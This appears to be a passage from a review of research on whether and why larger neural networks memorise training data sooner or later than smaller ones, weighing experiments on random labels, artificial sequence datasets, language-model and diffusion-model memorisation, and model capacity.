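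The learning rate is the most likely remaining cause. Nguyen and colleagues' largest models and Song and Ye's widest networks both did worse at a fixed rate. Panwar and colleagues may have worked in a similar range. Song and Ye compared three rates, but only on two fairly small networks, so their comparison doesn't establish whether the learning rate is the cause.

A fixed learning rate would matter most if the datasets were small relative to the models. Larger models then gain little from their extra capacity, so a slight disadvantage from the learning rate could make them memorise more slowly than smaller ones. The choice of threshold could also matter. Nguyen and colleagues report times only for thresholds of 90% or more, as do Song and Ye. Smaller models can be ahead at lower thresholds, as they were in Tirumala and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia text.

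The data could also be responsible. A model needs about 17 bits to tell one of 100,000 random binary sequences from the rest, whereas with a large vocabulary one or two tokens may be enough. Álvarez Lucendo argues that the number of earlier tokens a model must combine to identify a sequence affects how quickly it memorises. It is unknown whether this changes which model sizes memorise first. Panwar and colleagues' claim also covers data with weak patterns, on which neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Song and Ye timed memorisation. A delay that occurred only on such data would not conflict with either group's results.

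## Experiments that vary how much pattern the data contains

If a network looks for patterns before it memorises, changing the patterns in the data should change when it memorises. Several experiments do this, and they give more direct evidence about the suggested cause of the delay than comparisons of model size do.

### Patterns before noise

The view that networks fit patterns first comes largely from an experiment on images. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on CIFAR10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on new images peaked before accuracy on the training images was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels. A network that stored examples one by one would have fitted true and random labels at the same rate and gained little accuracy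 on new images.

Arpit and colleagues also trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which of 1,000 training examples it got right. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others almost never. When the inputs were random noise, how often it got each example right varied no more than expected by chance. When the images were real but the labels random, the variation was greater than chance, which they take as a sign that the networks used some shared patterns. For example, several similar pictures may happen to receive the same random label. Networks can therefore pick up accidental patterns in randomly labelled data, but this experiment does not show that doing so delays memorisation.

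The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) suggests why networks learn patterns first. Early in training, the gradients from noisy examples partly cancel, while those from examples with a shared pattern add up. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes a parameter by one unit. The total is 10,000 units if they all push in the same direction, but typically about √10,000, or 100, if each pushes in a random direction, which is a hundredth as much. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) similarly describes how deep linear networks, a simplified kind that is easier to analyse mathematically, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorise noise late.

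When data mixes pattern and noise, a network learns the pattern first because the weight updates from examples that share it add up. The network doesn't have to search for it. If an experimenter removes the pattern, the network has no earlier stage to complete before it can memorise. Learning the pattern first in mixed data is therefore poor evidence that a network loses time on patternless data.

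Arpit and colleagues, whose study made "patterns first" a common view, also tested the effect of network size and found the opposite of delayed memorisation. They trained networks with different numbers of hidden units on 50,000 examples and counted the epochs each needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Networks with more units needed fewer epochs, up to a limit, and the reduction was greater when noise had replaced some of the inputs.

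They also found that dropout can considerably slow the fitting of random labels with little effect on what a network learns from real images. A training setting can therefore cause a delay that appears only on random data.

### Random strings with favoured letter pairs

In Speicher and colleagues' random-string experiments, a model first learns which letters occur. They call this stage the guessing phase and what follows the memorisation phase. In one experiment, they trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, repeatedly on the same string of 1,024 letters. After about eight epochs it reached the chance plateau, where its predictions were spread as evenly as possible over the alphabet. The predictions then narrowed to a single letter at each position.

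For a given model, the guessing phase was equally long for alphabets of 2 to 26 letters, but the model then memorised strings from larger alphabets sooner. Pythia-1B did not finish memorising strings from the two-letter and four-letter alphabets within 100 epochs. The cause seems to be entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a letter. When the researchers kept all 26 letters but used "a" so often that the entropy fell to that of a smaller alphabet, memorisation slowed in a similar way.

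Models were also slow to memorise a two-letter string in which both letters were equally common, so slow memorisation does not require a pattern like the frequent "a".

Another experiment comes close to directly testing the pattern-seeking explanation. Speicher and colleagues gave each letter a favoured successor, up to 64 times as likely as any other letter, while keeping all letters equally common overall. In a 26-letter alphabet, a factor of 64 means that the favoured letter comes next 64/(64 + 25), or 72%, of the time. Learning the pairs then reduces the information needed to specify the next letter from 4.7 bits to about 2.2. The models learned the pairs during the guessing phase and predicted letters more accurately as a result, but they finished memorising at roughly the same epoch regardless of how strongly the successors were favoured.

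If larger models memorise later because they search for patterns first, an easy pattern should have ended the search sooner, but it made no consistent difference. The explanation could still be right if the search takes equally long whether or not it succeeds, or if models keep searching after they find the first pattern. Both versions are harder to test than the original explanation.

Larger models in the same family tended to memorise the strings faster. This comparison avoids one weakness of the experiments with a fixed learning rate, because the researchers searched for the rates that gave the fastest convergence and used different ones for different models. However, the models had already trained on ordinary text, and the larger ones may have gained more from it.

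The Llama-2 models had no guessing phase on ordinary letters. Before any training on a string, they could infer its alphabet from about 100 letters of context. When the researchers built alphabets from arbitrary tokens instead, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 went through a guessing phase. Here, better pattern detection shortened the stage before memorisation.

### Telling sequences apart

Once a model had memorised most of a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet, it could usually recall a letter from a short stretch of text just before it. Short stretches worked less well with smaller alphabets. This suggests that some random data take longer to memorise partly because the model needs more context to identify its position in the string.

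Álvarez Lucendo develops this idea in the thesis that Panwar supervised. In most experiments, a small transformer receives the first 50 tokens of a sequence and must reproduce the next 50 without error. One experiment mixed 250 passages from Wikipedia with 250 random sequences. When the random sequences consisted of digits, the model memorised the Wikipedia passages first, as Panwar and colleagues had found. It memorised the random sequences first when their tokens came from a vocabulary of 10,000.

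A preference for patterns does not predict this reversal, because random tokens have no more pattern when they come from a larger vocabulary. The reversal is expected if memorisation depends on how easily the model can tell sequences apart. A given digit appears at a given position in about 25 of the 250 random sequences, whereas a token from the larger vocabulary almost always appears there in only one. The bursts that Panwar and colleagues saw in mixed datasets may therefore partly reflect how easily a model can distinguish the sequences within each part. The comparison may be flawed, however, because the model used fixed numerical representations of tokens taken from GPT-2, and those for digits may resemble one another more than those for 10,000 assorted tokens do.

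Another experiment, by Álvarez Lucendo, kept the information in each prefix constant at 240 bits across five datasets of 2,000 sequences. The prefixes ranged from 120 tokens with four possible values each to 24 tokens with 1,024 possible values each. The continuations were random and of equal length in every dataset. Models memorised them faster when the prefix had fewer, more distinctive tokens. With 1,024 values, two tokens are enough to single out almost any sequence, since the expected number of others that match both is 2,000/1,024², or about 0.002. With four values, it takes about eight tokens to come close to that. The slower datasets also had longer prefixes, which gave the model more positions to choose from, so the experiment does not separate the effects of length and distinctiveness.

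### K-arity

Álvarez Lucendo measures the difficulty of identification by the number of prefix tokens a model must read together. A dataset has K-arity K if K prefix tokens, together with the position in the sequence, fix each token of the continuation, and no smaller selection of those K tokens does. In symbols,

H(x_t | K chosen prefix tokens, t) = 0

where x_t is the token at position t and H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, once the quantities after the bar are known. The chosen tokens can differ from one position to the next.

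The next table shows two small invented datasets with the same four prefixes.

| Prefix | Continuation in dataset A | Continuation in dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| a a | x | x |
| a b | x | y |
| b a | y | y |
| b b | y | x |

In dataset A, the first token determines the continuation, so K = 1. In dataset B, prefixes that start with "a" lead to x once and y once, and the second token alone is equally uninformative. Both tokens are needed to determine the continuation, so K = 2. A model that reads only one token can get all four sequences right in dataset A but only two in dataset B. Each dataset contains two x's and two y's, so symbol frequencies do not explain the difference.

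In the experiments, models memorised datasets with K = 1 faster than those with K = 2, and those with K = 2 faster than those with K = 3.

A second scale in the thesis describes where the deciding tokens are.

| Conditioning level | What fixes the next token |
|---|---|
| 0 | The previous token and the position |
| 1 | The same, plus one prefix token at a fixed place |
| 2 | The same as level 0, plus one earlier token whose place depends on the position |
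| p | The whole prefix |

Álvarez Lucendo built these datasets by drawing a random output token the first time each combination of deciding tokens and position occurred, storing it in a lookup table, and reusing it whenever the combination recurred. Each dataset had 6,000 sequences and a vocabulary of 100. Models finished level 0 first, then level 1, then level 2.

### How much there is to store

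The harder datasets also contain more arbitrary material, which could be a simpler explanation for both orderings. The next table applies the lookup method to K-arity, assuming 6,000 sequences, 100 possible tokens and 50 tokens per continuation, as in the datasets for the levels.

| K | Possible combinations at each position | Different table entries in the training data | Average uses of each entry |
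|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 60 |
| 2 | 10,000 | about 226,000 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | about 299,000 | 1.0 |

At K = 1, about 60 sequences share each entry, so a model that has learned the table can complete sequences it has never seen. Under the strict definition, this is mostly pattern learning. At K = 3, nearly every entry belongs to a single sequence, and the model has to memorise it. Raising K makes the tokens harder to combine, but it also turns patterned data into almost patternless data. The slower learning could therefore arise because identification matters, or because the model gets more practice on shared patterns.

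The results at each level fit the number of table entries well. At level 0, the last token of the prefix determines the whole continuation, so the 6,000 sequences have at most 100 different continuations. When Álvarez Lucendo raised the number of sequences from 500 to 24,000, the number of updates needed at level 0 hardly changed, while levels 1 and 2 took longer. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the table has at most 10 × 10 × 50 = 5,000 entries, and models learned all three levels within about 200 updates, even though individual tokens are least distinctive at that vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, nearly every sequence needs its own entries at both levels 1 and 2, and the two levels took about equally long.

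The number of different entries doesn't explain everything. One level 2 rule uses the token two places back and should create about as many entries as level 1, yet models still learned it more slowly. An experimenter could separate the two causes by comparing K = 1 with 10,000 possible prefix tokens against K = 2 with 100, keeping the output vocabulary the same. Both settings have 10,000 possible combinations at each position. For now, the experiment with 240-bit prefixes is the better evidence for identification, because all five datasets had the same amount of random material to memorise.

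### Identification or a search for patterns

If the delay comes from learning to identify the sequence, a model can be slow on random data without searching for patterns that aren't there. In dataset B, neither token predicts anything alone, so training doesn't consistently favour using either one. A model could stay at chance for a long time before it learned to combine them. If this counts as a search, it is for a combination that does identify the sequence.

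The identification account gives reason to expect a delay in larger models only if they are slower to find the right tokens. In the thesis, however, a model with 24 million parameters learned every level in far fewer updates than one with 6 million, with a smaller gap between levels. The larger model also had four layers instead of one, which may have made it easier to combine tokens. The comparison shows that a larger model can learn faster when the rule is hard to find, but it does not test the effect of model size on patternless data, because all these datasets contained lookup rules.

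Álvarez Lucendo could not detect the effect of identification in natural text. Models memorised Wikipedia passages with a unique token at a fixed place in the prefix about as fast as passages without one. Translating the prefix made little difference, and neither did adding an identifier to the translation. Models also memorised 100 passages and nine paraphrases of each about as fast as 1,000 unrelated passages, although the paraphrases should have made the passages harder to tell apart. Ordinary text may contain so many clues that adding or removing one does not matter, or the account may hold only for artificial data.

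### A rule and random bits in the same example

A more direct way to compare patterned and patternless material is to put both in every training example. Lee and No (2026) did this in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which compares two strings. The network receives two five-letter strings drawn from a four-letter alphabet and must produce a grid of 36 scores.

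The top-left score is 0, and scores along the top and left edges fall by 5 at each step. Every other score is the largest of three numbers:

1. The score diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two corresponding letters match or minus 4 if they do not.
2. The score directly above, minus 5.
3. The score directly to the left, minus 5.

If the first letters match, for example, the first inner score is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. If they differ, it is −4. An answer counts as correct only if all 36 scores are right.

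So and colleagues trained transformers on between 200 and 100,000 examples. With few examples, the networks fitted the training grids but could not produce new ones. At dataset sizes where the networks began to solve new problems, adding examples reduced the number of updates needed to reach 98% accuracy on the training data, even though there was more to fit. The researchers infer that a partly learned rule was helping the networks fit the training data. Beyond a certain dataset size, the networks needed more updates to reach 98% accuracy on new problems. The researchers attribute this to the last errors, which the rule does not remove and the network must fit example by example.

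The slowdown appears only when training time is measured in updates; larger datasets needed fewer epochs. Three-digit multiplication, which has much shorter answers, showed no slowdown.

The researchers then added four random bits to the end of each grid. With small datasets, training accuracy on the grid and on the bits rose at about the same time. With larger datasets, the networks fitted the whole grid before the four bits. This is good evidence that networks fit rule-governed material before random material, because both parts belong to the same examples and appear equally often.

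This does not show that learning the rule delayed memorisation of the random bits. The network can learn the rule from every example, but it can memorise an example's bits only through repeated training on that example. With 100,000 examples and 50,000 updates of 160 examples each, it trains on each example only 80 times, so memorising the bits would take long even if learning the rule caused no delay. To show a delay, the researchers would have to train the same network on the same bits without a learnable grid and find that it memorised them sooner.

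Early in training, accuracy on the training grids was close to the sum of accuracy on the random bits and accuracy on new grids. In the interpretation of So and colleagues, the first part reflects memorisation and the second reflects use of the rule. If so, both were under way at once, which counts against a strict sequence of search and then memorisation. The sum is only a rough guide, because a network may not memorise a grid of 36 scores as quickly as four bits. Networks with three to six layers showed the same broad pattern on the grids, but the researchers do not compare how quickly these networks memorised the bits.

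### Larger models that miss the rule

Song and Ye's larger networks fitted modular division problems before they learned the rule, which counts against the idea that larger models search harder for patterns. Barron and White (2025) report a similar result for very small transformers in *Too Big to Think*. They trained some models on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7, and others of the same designs on 50 statements about capital cities, which a model can only memorise.

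| Parameters in the arithmetic model | Correct answers to the omitted problems | Capital cities recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

All the larger models answered the training problems correctly. Barron and White conclude that the smallest model had to find some of the underlying structure because it could not store the answers, while the larger models were able to memorise them and did so. The largest model still failed on the omitted problems after 1.5 million training steps. No model trained on both tasks together solved the omitted problems, whatever its size.

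The evidence is thin. The 40 answers are ten attempts at each of only four problems, and the table gives each model's best result during training. The smallest model had not learned arithmetic in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions right and fewer than 5% of the subtractions. The largest model used a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others, but that does not explain the contrast among the three smaller models, which shared the same settings. The result also held when all four models had the same dropout and weight decay.

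The model with 5,260 parameters briefly got a couple of the omitted additions right early in training, then lost the ability after about 5,000 steps. Supporters of the pattern-seeking explanation might cite this result, and the model may have begun to find the rule. But if so, memorisation replaced the rule early, whereas in overthinking the search for a rule would delay memorisation.

The larger models could also have found some other regularity that fits the training problems but fails on the omitted ones. Four wrong answers aren't enough to tell whether they did this or stored each sum separately. But the larger models did not find the rule that the smallest one had at least partly found, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models search for rules more persistently.

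## Model size and memorisation in natural text and images

Natural text and photographs mix patterns with details that nobody could infer, such as a phone number in a letter or a wrong label on a picture. Training accuracy therefore reflects both learning the patterns and memorising the details. Larger models usually reach higher training accuracy, but in one well-known experiment the smaller models were more accurate early in training.

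### Larger language models on Wikipedia text

Tirumala and colleagues measured how quickly language models of different sizes memorise their training text. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on two tasks. In causal language modelling, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it. In masked language modelling, the model predicts hidden tokens, here 15% of the total, from the text on both sides.

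In causal language modelling on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer epochs to reach 90% accuracy on the training text. They were generally faster at thresholds from 40% to 95%, though size made little difference at the lowest. Because learning rates varied with model size, the researchers also trained some of the models at a range of rates. At any given rate, the larger models still reached 90% sooner.

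Tirumala and colleagues then asked whether larger models memorise faster only because they overfit, that is, fit the training text at the expense of new text. For each model, they found the first epoch at which predictions on unseen text got worse, and measured accuracy on the training text before that point. Larger models were generally more accurate, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. However, they may have been more accurate partly because they are better at predicting text in general.

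Another of their experiments bears on whether models memorise by learning to tell sequences apart. When the researchers put a unique number in front of every training example, the 125-million-parameter model memorised the text faster. Part of the gain appeared when they added the numbers to the model's vocabulary without using them, and telling sequences apart cannot explain that part. Using the numbers brought a further gain, which supports the idea. Álvarez Lucendo found no comparable effect in Wikipedia passages, so the evidence from natural text is mixed. A model with 355 million parameters also memorised nouns and numerals sooner than verbs and adjectives, perhaps because names and numbers help to identify a passage.

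### The early lead of smaller models

In masked modelling on WikiText-103, smaller models memorised faster when the threshold τ was low, but lost that lead somewhere between τ = 0.6 and τ = 0.7.

This looks like the delay that Panwar and colleagues report, but Wikipedia text is full of patterns, so the early lead at a threshold of 0.5 may show only that smaller models learned the regularities of English sooner. To check, an experimenter could subtract each model's accuracy on hidden words in unseen text from its accuracy on hidden words in the training text. The next table shows this subtraction with invented figures for one early epoch.

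| Model (invented data) | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on unseen text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Large | 45% | 38% | 7 points |

The small model has higher training accuracy, but the large model has gained more from seeing these particular passages. The reverse is equally possible, so training accuracy alone does not show which model has gained more from seeing them.

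The early lead is also poor support for the pattern-seeking explanation. If larger models put more of their early training into finding patterns, they should do well early in training on text with many patterns, but they did worse at first on masked Wikipedia text.

The training settings suggest a more ordinary cause for the larger models' slow start. The smallest model's peak learning rate was six times that of the largest. Its batches held about half a million tokens instead of two million, so one epoch of WikiText-103 gave it about 206 updates and the largest model about 52. With fewer and smaller steps per epoch, a large model could easily start slowly for reasons unrelated to its size. Causal modelling used the same batch sizes and showed no clear early lead for smaller models at the thresholds studied. But it trains on a target at every position, while masked modelling has targets at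 only 15% of positions, so a slow start might last for more epochs in masked modelling. The comparison at fixed learning rates does not test this, since it covered only causal modelling and a threshold of 0.9.

The smaller models' lead did not reappear when Tirumala and colleagues trained masked models on a much larger corpus of about 39 billion tokens. Larger models reached every threshold they examined faster, including the low ones. But they also measured time in updates instead of epochs, which favours larger models because each of their updates covers up to four times as much text. They scored each model on the batch it was currently training on, and much of that text was new to the model because the corpus was so large. The result therefore largely reflects how quickly models learn to predict text.

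### Forgetting between exposures

A model that forgets less between two encounters with the same passage should need fewer encounters to memorise it. Tirumala and colleagues measured forgetting by inserting unseen passages into training once and then continuing with the usual text. Accuracy on the inserted passages fell quickly at first, then levelled off at a higher value in larger models. The researchers interpret this as less forgetting, though some of the difference must come from larger models being better at predicting text in general.

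Repeating the passages several times raised the level by about a percentage point. Spacing out the repetitions changed it by only about 0.1 percentage points, however long the gaps were. The repetition experiments used only the 125-million-parameter model, so they do not show whether the effect of spacing depends on model size.

In a later experiment, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models from the openly available OLMo family, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing two items according to a hidden ordering. Ordinary text does not contain this material, which makes retention easier to measure.

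Each example in either task consisted of two input tokens and an answer token. The inputs came from 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, so knowing what these tokens usually mean didn't help. With 100 choices for each input, each task had 10,000 possible examples. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half. A model could reach low loss on the training half by memorising the answers or by learning the rule, but only learning the rule would give high accuracy on the test half.

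Across runs, the frequency of a task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, 50,000 updates include about 5,000 examples, so each training example appears roughly once. Larger models learned tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could, and reached lower training loss and higher test accuracy. Only larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking on modular addition.

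To isolate retention, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and varied their spacing. They inserted N examples every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large gaps raised loss on the task. When 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, larger models kept more of what they had gained from each group.

Larger models also needed fewer presentations of rare random binary sequences, but Nguyen and colleagues' calculation for these sequences left out forgetting. Larger models may have this advantage partly because they forget less between presentations, as they did in the OLMo runs. The two cases differ because an OLMo model could retain part of a rule from one example to the next, while random sequences have no rule to learn.

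### Why rare material survives in larger models

Huang and colleagues explain these results with a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has a list of features, meaning combinations of the input numbers that help to produce the answer. A network of width N has room for N features. Each feature has a utility,

u = π × λ

where π is the share of training examples that belong to the task and λ is how much of the task's answer the feature accounts for. The researchers prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utilities.

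Suppose that two tasks make up 95% and 5% of the data, and that λ falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the rate the researchers used in their simulations. The utilities are then as follows.

| Feature | Utility in the frequent task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 0.038 | 0.002 |

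A network with room for four features uses all of them for the frequent task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with room for five also learns the first feature of the rare task, because 0.050 is more than 0.038. The narrower network could represent the rare task if it had nothing else to learn, but representing it here would raise the network's total loss.

Width also affects how long a network retains a rare feature it has begun to learn. The frequent task changes the parameters only to the extent that the network still makes errors on it. In a wide network, those errors and the updates they cause soon become small, so most of what the network has learned about the rare task remains. In a narrow network, the frequent task keeps producing large updates, which undo progress on the rare one. In simulations that withheld a rare task for 1,280 updates at a time, narrow networks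 learned some of it at each reappearance and then lost nearly all of it, while wide networks retained enough to build on when the task returned.

Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence of this interference in the OLMo models. They selected the neurons most involved in the comparison task and calculated which direction of change in those neurons' parameters would most improve performance on it. They then measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched that direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged close to zero in the billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely from batch to batch.

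The large swings are the better evidence of damage, because they can outweigh the small, infrequent push from the task itself. The average of 0.10 does not itself show damage, since a positive value means that ordinary text happened to push the parameters in a useful direction. The measurement covers a few neurons in the first layer for one task. In the OLMo runs, the researchers varied the frequency of the tasks but not their complexity.

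For a rare task, a small model may be unable to catch up at all. Huang and colleagues begin from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data the last term disappears, but A/N^α remains. If α is about 0.46, a common estimate for language models, doubling the number of parameters removes about 27% of this term, which extra data cannot reduce. For some of the data, then, T(N, τ) would be infinite in the small model and finite in the large one. The researchers note that the formula may not hold in the limit, and use it only to motivate their experiments.

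Only the larger OLMo models found the rule for modular addition, which supporters of the pattern-seeking explanation could cite as evidence. In the experiments of Song and Ye and of Barron and White, however, smaller models did better at finding rules. Competition from ordinary text may explain the difference, because a small OLMo model also has to predict billions of words, whereas Song and Ye's small networks had only modular division to learn and could use all their capacity for it. Finding the rule also did not slow memorisation in the larger OLMo models. When they grokked, they fitted the training examples before they generalised, whereas the pattern-seeking explanation has models search for a rule first and memorise after the search fails.

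### Patterns before copies in diffusion models

Image generators are a clearer case of models learning patterns before they memorise. A diffusion model produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this from training images with added noise. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce only its training images.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR10 images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. At first, loss fell equally on training images and unseen ones. Then the two losses diverged, and the models began to produce copies. By the end of training, nearly all the images generated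 by the models trained on the fewest images were copies, compared with about 1% for the model trained on the most.

In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, the researchers trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same noise. Early in training, before memorisation began, the models produced nearly identical faces even though they had no training image in common, so they must have been relying on patterns that the two sets shared. Once memorisation began, their outputs drifted apart, each towards its own training set.

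The number of updates before memorisation began was roughly proportional to the number of training examples. Favero and colleagues found the same relation in a text model with 165 million parameters. They explain it by how much each example contributes to an update. When an update averages over P examples, details found in only one of them have a weight of 1/P, so doubling the dataset halves the speed at which the model learns those details. Details that all the examples share keep their full weight. For kernel regression, a method that behaves like certain very wide networks and is easier to analyse, the researchers derive

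τ_mem ≳ P / σ^ν

Here τ_mem is the number of updates before memorisation begins (not the accuracy threshold τ), σ is the amount of noise the model must remove, and ν depends on how smooth the method's functions are. The expression gives a lower bound. The time to learn the shared patterns, by contrast, does not depend on P.

In simulations with small networks, Favero and colleagues found that memorisation began after about the same number of updates whether each update used a few examples or all of them, even though this changes how often the network sees each example. For example, if memorisation begins after 5,000 updates on a dataset of 10,000 examples, a network trained in batches of 100 has by then seen each example 50 times, while one trained on the whole dataset at every update has seen each example 5,000 times. Attri and Guth's formula for image classifiers with random labels is partly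 consistent with this finding, because converting it from epochs to updates gives a constant plus a term proportional to the number of images.

These models learn shared patterns before they memorise individual details, but learning the patterns need not delay memorisation. In the kernel calculation, the errors on both shrink from the first update, each at its own rate, so removing the patterns would not change how long the details take. Networks may not behave exactly like kernel methods, however.

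Favero and colleagues also trained models on strings from an artificial grammar, which comes closer to testing whether an unsuccessful search causes a delay. Each eight-symbol string was built in three rounds. In each round, every symbol was replaced by a pair of symbols, following rules that had been chosen at random and then fixed. They estimate that a model needs about 4,096 strings to learn all the rules. When trained on 256 strings, the model produced grammatical strings only when it copied its training data. When trained on 16,384, it learned the grammar and began to copy much later.

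Memorisation began at a point roughly proportional to the number of strings, both above and below 4,096. This is evidence against the idea that a fruitless search delays memorisation, since such a search should have made the model with 256 strings start later than its dataset size would suggest. The proportionality is only approximate, so a modest delay is still possible.

The paper's title refers to the fact that a very large model need not memorise if training stops early enough. The main experiments vary the number of examples and do not compare small and large models on the same data, so they provide evidence about the suggested cause of overthinking but not about whether larger models memorise later.

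### The effect of leaving an image out

None of these measures establishes, for a single natural example, whether a model could have inferred the answer from the rest of the data. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, used a score that does:

memorisation score = (accuracy on the example when it is in the training set) − (accuracy on it when it is left out)

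Suppose a small network always classifies a certain photograph correctly if it was trained on it, and 40% of the time if it wasn't. The photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. If a larger network also always classifies it correctly after training on it, but manages 70% without, the score is only 0.3, because the larger network's accuracy depends less on training on that photograph. To estimate the scores, the researchers trained networks of each size on 400 random subsets of the data and compared those trained on an image with those that weren't.

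On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average memorisation score rose as networks grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly up to 110 layers. Networks with more than 20 layers fitted nearly all the training images, but their accuracy on new images kept improving with depth. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the networks never fitted all the training images, and the average memorisation score kept rising with size.

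Lukasik and colleagues write in their abstract that memorisation decreases in larger models for most examples. Their counts for CIFAR-100 do not support "most", whether they ignore changes smaller than 0.05 or 0.10.

| How the score changes as networks get larger | Share of images, ignoring changes below 0.05 | Share of images, ignoring changes below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays about the same | 24.3% | 39.5% |
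| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rises and then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Under either cut-off, more images had steadily rising scores than steadily falling ones. The rising group included many ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. When a picture is mislabelled, a better network that has not trained on it is more likely to give the sensible answer, so the gap between the two accuracies widens.

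The researchers calculated the score from networks that had finished training, so a falling score does not mean that larger networks memorise later. A network that fitted a picture in the fifth epoch can have the same score as one that took fifty epochs. On patternless data, the score would barely depend on size. With 100 equally likely random labels, a network that has not seen an example predicts its label correctly about 1% of the time, so every network that eventually fits the example scores about 0.99.

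Lukasik and colleagues also tried a substitute for the memorisation score that is quicker to compute and does depend on timing. It is the probability a network gives to the correct label, averaged over training, so examples learned early get high values. Earlier work had found a strong correlation between this average and a close relative of the memorisation score. However, the memorisation scores gathered near 0 and 1, increasingly so in larger networks, while most of the averages were high. How soon a network learns an example is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the network depends on having seen that example.

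### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

Developers may want to know whether a large model will reproduce private details from its training data before they pay for the full training run. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman and colleagues tested two ways to forecast what a large model will memorise. They used the Pythia models, which come in many sizes and were all trained on the same text in the same order. One forecast uses the sequences a smaller model has memorised, and the other uses those the large model has memorised partway through training.

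Biderman and colleagues used small models to forecast which sequences a large model would memorise. These forecasts had high precision but low recall, meaning that the large model memorised most of the sequences they named but also many that they missed. Forecasts were reliable only when they used a sizeable fraction of the computation needed to train the large model.

One would expect low recall if larger models memorise everything that smaller ones do and much more. Suppose smaller models instead memorised more patternless text, such as passwords or account numbers. The next table gives invented figures for a smaller and a larger model on a set of random strings, scored after both have trained on the same amount of text.

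| Invented case | Strings the small model memorised | Strings the large model memorised | Strings both memorised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model faster | 20 | 60 | 19 | 95% | 32% |
| Larger model delayed | 60 | 20 | 19 | 32% | 95% |

If the large model memorised with a delay, a forecast from the small model would give many false alarms but miss little, which is the less harmful kind of error for a developer worried about privacy. If the developer instead made the forecast from the partly trained large model during the delay, that model would have memorised few of the random strings, and the forecast would miss those it memorised later.

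The size of the effect would depend on when training ends. If the large model catches up before then, the small model's early lead won't make its forecast less accurate, though a check made halfway through training could still be misleading. Most strings in a large training corpus appear only once or a few times, so the large model might never catch up on them. A simple test in the Pythia models would be to compare the precision of small models' forecasts on random-looking strings and on ordinary sentences. If larger models memorise patternless text later, precision should be clearly lower on the random-looking strings.

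## Theory: capacity, implicit bias and learning rate

Besides differing in its ability to find patterns, a larger network can store more than a smaller one, each update changes its predictions by a different amount, and training may lead it to a different kind of solution. Most theoretical arguments about these differences predict that larger networks memorise sooner. An unsuitable learning rate is the clearest way to delay memorisation without any search for patterns.

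### Bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most information about its training data that a model can hold after training, whatever the data. They estimated it for small transformers of the GPT-2 design as follows:

1. Draw N random sequences of 704 bits each.
2. Train the model on them for a million updates, with 2,048 sequences in each.
3. Subtract the model's total loss on the data, in bits, from 704N to get the number of bits stored.
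4. Repeat for different values of N and take the highest result.

Models with enough capacity stored small datasets almost completely, but on larger datasets the number of stored bits levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is the contents of roughly 36,000 sequences. Across all the models, stored bits rose with size at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual designs ranging from 2.9 to 3.9.

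These models used 16 bits for each parameter. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage.

Morris and colleagues call their capacity estimate a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss better solutions. The estimate also depends on how long training lasts, so a model that memorises slowly can look like one with little capacity. On datasets of 4 million and 8 million sequences, one of their models had stored only about 82% and 55% of its usual total when training ended, and they expect more training would have raised both percentages.

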